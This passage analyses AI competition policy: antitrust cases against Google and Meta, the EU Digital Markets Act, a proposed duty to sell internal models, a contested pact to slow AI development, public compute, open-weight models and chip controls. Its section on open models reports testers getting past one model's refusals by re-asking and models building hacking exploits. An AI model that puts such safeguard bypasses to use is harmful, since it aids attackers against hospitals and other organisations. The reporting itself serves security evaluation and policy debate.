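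Merger law can reach deals in which no company changes hands. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, though it allowed the deal. A few months later, in March 2025, it decided after a 15-month review that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not count as a merger.

The US government has shown little interest in going further. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He pointed out that at least five developers were competing at the frontier.

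### When a supplier turns a rival away

If Google stopped renting compute to Anthropic, its competitor, Anthropic would probably struggle to win an antitrust case. American companies may generally choose their customers. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, explains the narrow exception, which a federal court set out as a three-part test in a case against Facebook:

- The monopolist used to deal with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
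- It still sells the same product to similar customers.
- It gave up short-term profit by refusing, and the only conceivable reason was to harm competition.

If Anthropic could show that Google had a monopoly, it could meet the first two conditions. The third would be much harder, because Google could answer that it needed the chips for its own models. Slawson considers a cloud company that takes compute away from rivals and gives it to its own AI division, whose model barely improves. That improvement may only be a pretext, but under a strict reading of the test it would defeat the claim. To judge whether it was a pretext, an agency would need to know how much the model gained from the extra compute, and companies increasingly keep such results secret.

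Slawson therefore wants new laws to enforce "compute neutrality", under which suppliers would have to sell compute as if they had no AI business of their own. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* goes further and considers structural separation. Congress set a precedent in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Separation would remove Google's motive to withhold chips from Anthropic, but also any savings from designing chips and models together.

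### Google's search monopoly

The Justice Department's case against Google, the longest-running American case, shows how courts may treat AI products. The department sued in October 2020 over Google's dominance of internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default.

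The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to order the sale, but he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser, voice assistant and Gemini AI app. Google must also share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Google is still allowed to pay for default placement, though Mehta later limited such deals to one year.

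Generative AI played little part in the original complaint, but it influenced the remedies. Mehta included Gemini in them so that Google could not use the same contracts to dominate chatbots. But he also saw well-funded AI companies as the strongest challengers to Google in decades, which was a reason not to break Google up. Wheeler and Baer (2025) argue in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* that the decision shows the need for forward-looking rules.

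Both sides appealed. Enforcers want the court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case say that without such a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it won customers by being better, and argued in October that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

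The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about what the original order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google told the trial court enforcers were demanding measures beyond what the court had intended.

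American agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and have failed each time (Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). In one of these cases, about advertising technology, a judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its system to competitors but refused to split the company (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Structural separation of AI companies would therefore probably need a new law.

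### WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

European authorities can sometimes act much faster. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp that would ban general-purpose AI chatbots starting in January 2026, leaving its own Meta AI without rivals in the app. Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating Meta AI, extended its inquiry to the new terms in November. In December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the investigation continued. Authorities can issue such an interim order when a company appears to be breaking the law and waiting for a final decision could cause irreparable harm.

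The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order interim measures too. Meta offered in March to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year in return for a fee.

A fee can exclude rivals almost as well as a ban. Suppose a chatbot company had to pay Meta five cents for each message its chatbot sent. A user who received 20 answers a day would cost the company €30 a month, which is more than many people pay for a chatbot subscription. Meta AI would bear no real cost, because any fee would go from one part of Meta to another. A duty to give access therefore does little unless someone also supervises the price.

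The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers" without requiring proof that they have abused their position. Gatekeepers are normally companies that meet a threshold for revenue or market value and whose platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. They may not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals. They must let users take their data elsewhere and give competitors access to certain features. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

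Generative AI is not on the Act's list of platform services, although search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing are. The Commission has therefore approached AI through these other services. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers, and aimed to finish within about a year. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do, one on rival AI services' access to the Android features that Gemini uses and the other on sharing search data, including whether chatbot companies qualify to receive it.

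Google is appealing the resulting decisions, which it says would expose people's "private search history without sufficient anonymization" and weaken security on Android (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The privacy concern is reasonable, because searches can identify a person even without a name. But Google also has a commercial reason to keep the data, so an independent body should judge how much anonymisation is enough.

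Data portability may matter more for AI later than it does now. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) describes asking makers of AI gadgets at a trade fair what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices. All of them said they could switch with a click. Switching will be harder for someone whose assistant has spent years learning their habits and handling their accounts, unless they can move the assistant's records to a competitor.

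### Acting too early or too late

Goldstein and Salib argue that even if AI were a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They object above all to utility-style regulation, in which the government sets the price and quality of a single company's product. This works for water pipes, which change slowly, but even leading researchers disagree about how AI will advance. The way to find out is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator that fixed the product in advance would prevent most of those experiments. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, similarly questions why regulators have investigated AI and considered pre-emptive action while the market is still new.

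Supporters of early rules reply that waiting lets companies entrench themselves economically and politically. Antitrust cases deal with one company's conduct at a time and can take years. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate, even while its products change quickly.

The table compares the length of several proceedings with the pace of AI progress. It uses the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although progress was slower when the oldest cases began.

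| Proceeding | Length | Progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, from complaint to remedies | 58 months | 68 points |
| FTC case against Meta, from complaint to judgment | 59 months | 69 points |
| British review of Microsoft and OpenAI | 15 months | 18 points |
| FTC study of AI partnerships | 12 months | 14 points |
| EU decisions on Android and search data | At most 8 months | 9 points |
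| Italian order on WhatsApp, after the inquiry widened | About 1 month | 1 point |

The Justice Department sued Google two years before ChatGPT was released. A case as long as that one could begin and end after an intelligence explosion had settled which company would dominate. If progress were ten times faster, even a one-month order would span 12 points of progress. Agencies could use AI to read documents more quickly, but companies would still be entitled to hearings and appeals.

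The case against Meta supports both sides. The FTC sued in December 2020 to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, when the judge found that it no longer had a monopoly, partly because of competition from TikTok. The market had changed without help from the government, as Goldstein and Salib would predict. But if Meta harmed smaller rivals in the years before, the judgment came too late to help them.

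Early action is much easier to justify for some tools than for others. Goldstein and Salib's objection is convincing against regulated prices but weak against a ban on exclusive contracts, because such a ban lets more companies try their ideas. They accept that measures to increase competition fit their argument better than a managed monopoly does. Interim orders are a reasonable compromise because an authority can withdraw a mistaken order but often cannot revive a company that went bankrupt while waiting.

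### A duty to sell internal models

A company that keeps its best model to itself may break none of these rules. There is no market for a model it has never sold, so it has not excluded anyone from one. Under the Facebook test, it also has not stopped dealing with anyone.

Cotra's proposed duty to sell any model a company uses internally would fill this gap. She prefers it to keeping several companies at the same level, which would be hard to arrange and would leave each with less time to make its AI safe. The duty would let one company lead without being the only one to benefit. She says a third party would have to verify compliance, but leaves the details open.

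An auditor could start by checking whether the company's declared models and experiments account for all the chips it runs. If they accounted for only 900,000 of a million chips, the auditor would ask what the rest were used for. The auditor could also compare digital fingerprints of the models that staff and customers use. But a fingerprint changes completely after even slight retraining, so the company could give its staff a better version and call it an experiment. The rule would have to cover any version that did a substantial amount of useful work. It would also have to cover the software around the model and the time the model is allowed to spend on a problem, since both affect the results.

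The company could also comply on paper by charging a price nobody would pay. A regulator could cap the price at the cost of running the model plus a share of the cost of developing it:

maximum price = running cost + (development cost × (1 + allowed return)) / expected sales

Suppose running the model costs $5 per million tokens, developing it cost $1 billion and the regulator allows a 10% return on that $1 billion. If the company expects to sell 500 trillion tokens, the maximum price is $7.20 per million. If it expects to sell only 10 trillion, the maximum is $115. A company could therefore justify a high price by setting aside little capacity for customers, so the regulator would have to control capacity as well.

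One possible rule would bar a company from using more than half of a model's computing capacity itself while outsiders are waiting to buy. Thousands of customers would still have to share their half, while the company could devote its own to a single project. The rule would give outsiders much better tools for defence, but it would not make them as powerful as the company.

Customers would also need permission to use the model for AI research. If Cotra's rule let a company keep restrictions like those on Fable 5, its staff would still be the only people who could use its best model to build the next one.

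Timing is just as important. If progress became much faster, even a few months' delay before sale would leave customers far behind, but requiring immediate sale would leave no time for safety tests. A better rule would let the developer's staff test the model but not use it for research until customers could buy it.

Some models may be too dangerous to sell, for example because they could help a customer design a virus. A company could sell the public a version with safeguards and offer the full version to vetted laboratories and government bodies, much as Anthropic has done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If even that was too risky, the company should not be free to use the model as it liked, because it could then keep any model to itself by declaring it dangerous. An outside body could decide whether the danger was real and limit the company to testing the model and fixing the security flaws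 it found.

This exception would matter. When Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models in November 2026, a strict version of Cotra's rule would have required its staff to stop using them too. That would remove the advantage of holding models back, but companies would also lose more by pausing for genuine safety reasons, and might be less willing to do so.

### An exemption for slowing down together

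Competition law can also hinder safety, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Courts treat the most harmful agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever the reason behind them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would probably judge an agreement to test models together by the rule of reason. An agreement to delay better models is legally riskier, because customers normally benefit when rivals race to improve.

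The companies argue that no developer can risk slowing down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic has said it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead argued on Lawfare that uncertainty about antitrust law could prevent such a pause. He had warned earlier, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that this uncertainty might also deter joint safety tests and information sharing.

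In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Stan notes that the complaint does not claim the companies' safety concerns are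 fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Critics think the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Doctorow sees a commercial motive, because customers switch easily and each company has to keep paying for better models to retain them. A pact not to compete would end that expense, and public fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to allow it.

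Trump administration officials have been suspicious too. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, since a company might want regulation but need an agreement until it arrives. Congress has been more open to a limited measure. Senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

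Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement. One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the association could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement to slow AI down could fail for the same reason, even if the companies' safety concerns were sincere.

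Guidance would help most with cooperation that leaves companies free to compete. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* proposes a targeted measure to help American developers work together against foreign companies that copy their models' abilities. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller says existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Neither that measure nor Miller's reading of the law would give companies general permission to set the pace of AI together.

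An antitrust exemption that let AI developers agree to slow down would concentrate power, because a few chief executives could decide how quickly everyone gets better AI. They might also use the slowdown to divide up customers or keep stronger models for themselves. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary, and officials could change the limits without the companies' consent. If Congress allowed an agreement as a stopgap, it could require a government observer at every meeting, publish the terms, ban discussion of prices or customers, and make the exemption expire after a few months.

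## Public computing, open models and national AI programmes

A law that makes AI companies sell on fair terms still leaves customers dependent on those companies. Governments can reduce this dependence by paying for computing capacity that the public may use, and developers can reduce it by publishing their models' weights. Countries without a leading developer also risk having a foreign government decide which chips and models they can buy.

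### Using, adapting and building AI

A person who only wants to use AI needs a phone or computer, an internet connection, some money and a provider willing to serve them. A firm that wants to adapt a model, for example to a regional language, also needs data, a few engineers, some chips, and either the model's weights or a provider that allows retraining. Building a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips and researchers few employers can afford.

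| Goal | What is usually missing | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | Money, or a willing provider | Cheap open-weight models, or guaranteed access to closed ones |
| Adapt a model | Weights, engineers and up to a few hundred chips | Open-weight models plus a small grant of public compute |
| Build a small national model | Thousands of chips for several months | A national compute programme |
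| Build a frontier model | Hundreds of thousands of chips and billions of dollars | No public programme yet |

### Public compute in the United States, Europe and India

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves researchers, teachers and students. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent, with a new operations centre. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

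Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a guide for grant applicants, puts the award for the operations centre at $35 million. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, at its maximum of $15 billion a year, costs that much about every 20 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because the $35 million pays for coordination and support, while NAIRR's partners supply the computing. NAIRR's capacity therefore depends on what its partners choose to offer, and some of them are the companies whose power it might otherwise reduce. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) amended in June would require NAIRR to publish annual reviews of its performance and governance.

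European programmes have more money. EuroHPC JU, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, reports an investment of €2.6 billion in 19 "AI factories" across 16 countries. These are supercomputing centres where start-ups, small firms and researchers can apply for computing time and technical help. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and ranks among the world's ten most powerful, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

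In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 chips each. Bidding closed on 12 November. The plan calls for €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to DW. Governments will jointly buy computing time, which gives investors a guaranteed customer, the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform explains. Governments will not own the sites. Up to four projects can each get €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and member states will match these sums, according to CDE Almería.

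Most of this money has not been secured yet. The Next Web's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) put the amount secured at about €1 billion of the €30 billion. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects most of the public funds to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, so a gigafactory could be selected in 2026 and still wait years for its main customer to pay.

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. By February 2026 the mission offered roughly 38,000 chips in private companies' data centres and planned to add 20,000 more. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies can rent the chips for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The mission gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months to build models for Indian languages. OpenAI could have done the same amount of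 computation in about ten hours with the capacity it had at the end of 2025.

The table compares these programmes with OpenAI, which used the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s at that time. It assumes that every Indian chip is as powerful as an H100, which is generous, and that each gigafactory chip is 2.3 times as powerful as an H100.

| Public compute | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |
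|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 | 2.2% |
| One gigafactory (planned) | 230,000 | 13% |
| Seven gigafactories (planned) | 1,610,000 | 92% |

OpenAI's compute will have grown long before the gigafactories open. If it kept quadrupling every year, all seven gigafactories combined would equal about 6% of it by the end of 2027. Chips bought later would be more powerful than the table assumes, but probably not by enough to close that gap. The gigafactories would also divide their chips among thousands of users, whereas OpenAI can use a large part of its own for one training run.

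Public compute on this scale cannot produce a rival to OpenAI, but it can help experts keep working outside the companies. A university team needs only tens of chips to look for a secret loyalty in a published model, and people with these skills across 800 projects would be useful to any regulator or court. Maintaining this outside expertise may be the best reason to fund NAIRR.

### What open weights spread, and what they don't

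Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no provider can raise its price, change it or withdraw it. When Anthropic shut off its two best models in June 2026 to comply with a government order, a hospital that relied on them had to find a replacement, but one running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

Few hospitals have suitable computers, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone need about 1.5 terabytes of chip memory, which would take 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore rent the model from Moonshot or a cloud company. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the price as $10 per million tokens of output, half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller open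 models need far less hardware, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer chips match frontier performance within a year.

Open weights weaken the developer's control more than the cloud company's. Several cloud companies can host the same open model and compete on price, which is rarely possible with a closed model, but they all buy chips from the same few designers.

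Users also depend on the developer for the next version. Moonshot can stop publishing models at any time, which would leave people who have Kimi K3.1 Pro with a model that slowly becomes outdated. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed developers to pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from users. Developers of open models get less of this feedback because many people run the models elsewhere. The article still expects companies to adopt open models widely for repetitive tasks, where price matters more than a small gain in ability.

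### How far behind open models are

The best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring at least as well as each major open model on a broad index of tests and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, scoring 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

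The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. If the next one came four months after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would reach six months just before it arrived. Measuring on release day therefore gives the smallest lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with the three months it had found in October 2025. It equated the four months to 8 points on its capabilities index.

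Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests with unpublished questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers may train on questions like the public ones, deliberately or not. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company's staff get each model three months before its customers do, an open model three months behind what customers have is six months behind what staff have.

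### Cheap tools for attackers

Criminals can download open models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well, but each attempt with it cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

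DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards hardly slowed AISI down. The model sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban a customer, but once a model runs on an attacker's own machine, nobody can do this and the developer cannot recall the model.

Before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried a more durable safeguard by removing material about hacking from its training data and practice tasks, while keeping ordinary programming. The company wanted to avoid publishing a model that was better at hacking than any existing one, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Teaching a model skills it never learned takes more data and effort than training it to stop refusing, which is fairly easy.

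The safeguard had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with the hacking material left in solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement, presumably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was removed. A rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could still get a stronger model.

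A month later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers combine ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those resellers sell unauthorised access to models, so a ban on open weights would remove only one of the attackers' sources. The NCSC also said the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness, so ordinary security work still stops them if people do it in time.

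That time is getting shorter. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His argument is stronger where organisations are slow to update their software, as many are.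 But it supports keeping the most dangerous skills out of published models, as Moonshot partly did, rather than keeping all good models closed. A skill that would let one person kill thousands would need a much stricter rule, because removing a sixth of the improvement would be nowhere near enough.

### Who may buy chips

Open weights are of little use to a country that cannot get chips, and the United States largely decides who gets them. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing sales of one older Nvidia chip, the H200, case by case. Some friendly countries also need permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

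In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications abroad. A buyer gets good AI sooner than it could build its own, but every part comes from the United States, whose government could later restrict updates or spare parts.

The controls have limited China's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Some restricted chips still reach China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

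China's AI models have been set back much less than its chip supply. Moonshot's model is three months behind the leader, partly because followers can copy methods cheaply. The chip shortage does more to limit how many people a company can serve and how many copies of a model can do research at once. If AI research became largely automated, China could fall much further behind in models too.

The controls help everyone else by making it less likely that an authoritarian government will lead in AI, but they also give the American government power over countries that have done nothing to provoke it. Politics could also reduce the supply of open models. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. If officials counted publishing a model as exporting it, Chinese developers might have to weaken their open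 models or stop publishing them. The next-best open model, Amazon's, is three months behind theirs in ability.

### The New Delhi summit and the choices of middle powers

India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration came with a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources such as computing, and a shared collection of AI applications that other countries can copy. Both are voluntary, so the charter does not require any country to supply chips. Four months after the summit, the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two best models.

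A middle power, meaning a country with real economic or diplomatic weight but no AI developer to match the leaders, can pool resources with others. Even a whole region may not manage alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the power capacity of Europe's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. The world total would grow to about 370 gigawatts, so Europe's share would still be only slightly above 5%. Countries outside Europe, the United States and China would have around 11%. Together with Europe they would have about 16%, roughly as much as China.

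Such a pool would not function unless its members agreed on who could use the chips. The eighteen EU countries that took part in the gigafactory purchase already share a budget and a court, while India, Brazil, South Korea and the Gulf states share neither. American companies will also run some of the largest planned sites, including the one in the Emirates. The Next Web reports a similar criticism of the gigafactories, that renting "sovereign-branded capacity" on foreign hardware creates an illusion of independence.

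Building a national model gives a country more control over the model's languages and values, and trains engineers who can adapt other models. It makes little sense for most countries as a way to get the best AI. A government that adapts Kimi K3.1 Pro starts three months behind the leader, while one that trains its own model with a few thousand chips will probably end up years behind. The stronger reason to build a national model is that a country with its own engineers could carry on if the makers of open models stopped publishing them.

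Some middle powers could bargain instead. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would also "think twice" about cutting off a continent that hosts a meaningful share of the world's compute. In its ambitious scenario, Europe's share reaches 15% by 2031. Chip production is already close to its limit, so about nine percentage points of that would come out of the American share. The United States might not object if American companies owned the European sites, but Europe would then gain less bargaining power from them.

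Withholding ASML's machines would hurt Europe too, because it would also get fewer chips. Threats like this work best when a country makes them in advance and ties them to a specific demand. A middle power could ask the United States for a treaty promising not to cut off the country's access to frontier models without notice, and for copies of current models in data centres on the country's own territory. The copies would keep working during a dispute, even if the United States broke its promise.

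### Economic opportunity and defence after AGI

Public compute and open models could spread many of AI's benefits even if they stay a year behind the leading models. A model that can tutor, give medical advice or help with a small business in December 2026 will still be able to a year later, probably for much less money. Public compute and open models would help less where people compete with the company that has the best AI. If that company had much better AI and sold legal advice itself, independent lawyers using last year's model would lose customers to it, even if that model cost very little to run.

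After AGI, a shortage of chips might limit people more than a shortage of good models. Suppose a published AGI needed one H100 to do one person's job. The IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 chips could then run 38,000 AI workers, or roughly one for every 38,000 Indians, while OpenAI could have run 1.7 million with the compute it used at the end of 2025. Even if everyone had access to the weights, data-centre owners could run by far the most workers. Public computing programmes would have to grow enormously to give ordinary people a real share of that capacity.

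The lag between closed and open models matters most for cyber defence. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which it called "a significant step up in cyber capability" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, anyone could have this ability by about July 2027. Until then, organisations with access to the best closed models have time to fix their systems, which helps protect them from criminals.

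The lag puts everyone else at a disadvantage against the leading company, or a government that controls it, because they have to defend themselves with older AI. If progress became much faster, even a three-month lag would be a huge gap, and no existing public programme would close it. Defenders would need the current model, running on chips that the leader could not switch off.

A government could require developers to place a copy of each new model in a public data centre, to be used only for defending hospitals, power grids and other countries' governments. Each copy would be another target for thieves, and officials might use it for attack. Keeping a few well-guarded copies under independent governments would reduce the risk of officials misusing them. But the United States would have to agree to let its most valuable technology leave the country while it still had the lead.

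## Taxes, public funds and wider ownership of AI

If AI took over most paid work, people without savings would need another source of income, and cheap access to AI would not give them one. Most proposals would provide that income by taxing AI companies and their owners or by giving the public part of what they own.

| Tool | What it collects | When | From whom | Who controls the payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
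| Profit tax | Part of yearly profits | When a company is profitable | Companies | The legislature |
| Tax on AI use | Part of each sale | From the first sale | Developers and their customers | The legislature |
| Tax on capital | Part of the value of assets, or of the income from them | Every year | Owners of shares, machines and other assets | The legislature |
| American Equity Fund | 2.5% of the value of companies and land | Every year | Large companies and landowners | A law that pays every adult |
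| Sanders's wealth fund | Half of a company's shares | Once | The largest AI companies | Seven commissioners |
| Windfall Clause | Part of extremely large profits | Once profits pass 0.1% of world output | Companies that sign | Whoever the contract names |
| Shares of compute | Computing time | Continuously | Owners of data centres | Whoever runs the data centres |
| Bargaining over data | Licence fees | With each contract | AI developers | Associations of data suppliers |

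A universal basic income, meaning a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, is a way to spend this money, so it still needs one of these tools to fund it.

### Taxing companies that report losses

A profit tax raises nothing from a company without profits, even if investors value it at more than a trillion dollars. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, so a 21% tax on that quarter's profits would have raised nothing. Companies can also subtract past losses from later profits, so a developer may pay little tax for years after it becomes profitable.

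The next table applies three levies to a hypothetical company that matches Anthropic's third-quarter results in every quarter of the year and is worth $1.75 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth after its first day on the stock market. Amodei suggested the 3% rate on sales in a 2025 Axios interview.

| Levy | What it applies to | Raised in a year | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% of profits | A loss of $2.3 billion | $0 | $0 |
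| 3% of sales | $68 billion | $2 billion | $8 |
| 2.5% of market value | $1.75 trillion | $44 billion | $165 |

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. That is nearly 60% of current federal revenue and 73 times what the levy on market value raises from this company. The net cost would be lower if the government raised taxes on people who don't need the payment.

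The levy on market value raises the most because a share price reflects profits that investors expect many years from now. But the $44 billion it would raise is almost two-thirds of this company's sales. A company that loses money could not pay that much in cash every year, so it would have to pay in shares.

Sam Altman proposed such a levy in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the money and shares to every adult. Altman estimated that each adult could get $13,500 a year within a decade, partly because he expected AI to make companies and land much more valuable.

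Payment in shares gradually changes who owns a company. If the public kept all the shares it received, its stake after t years would be

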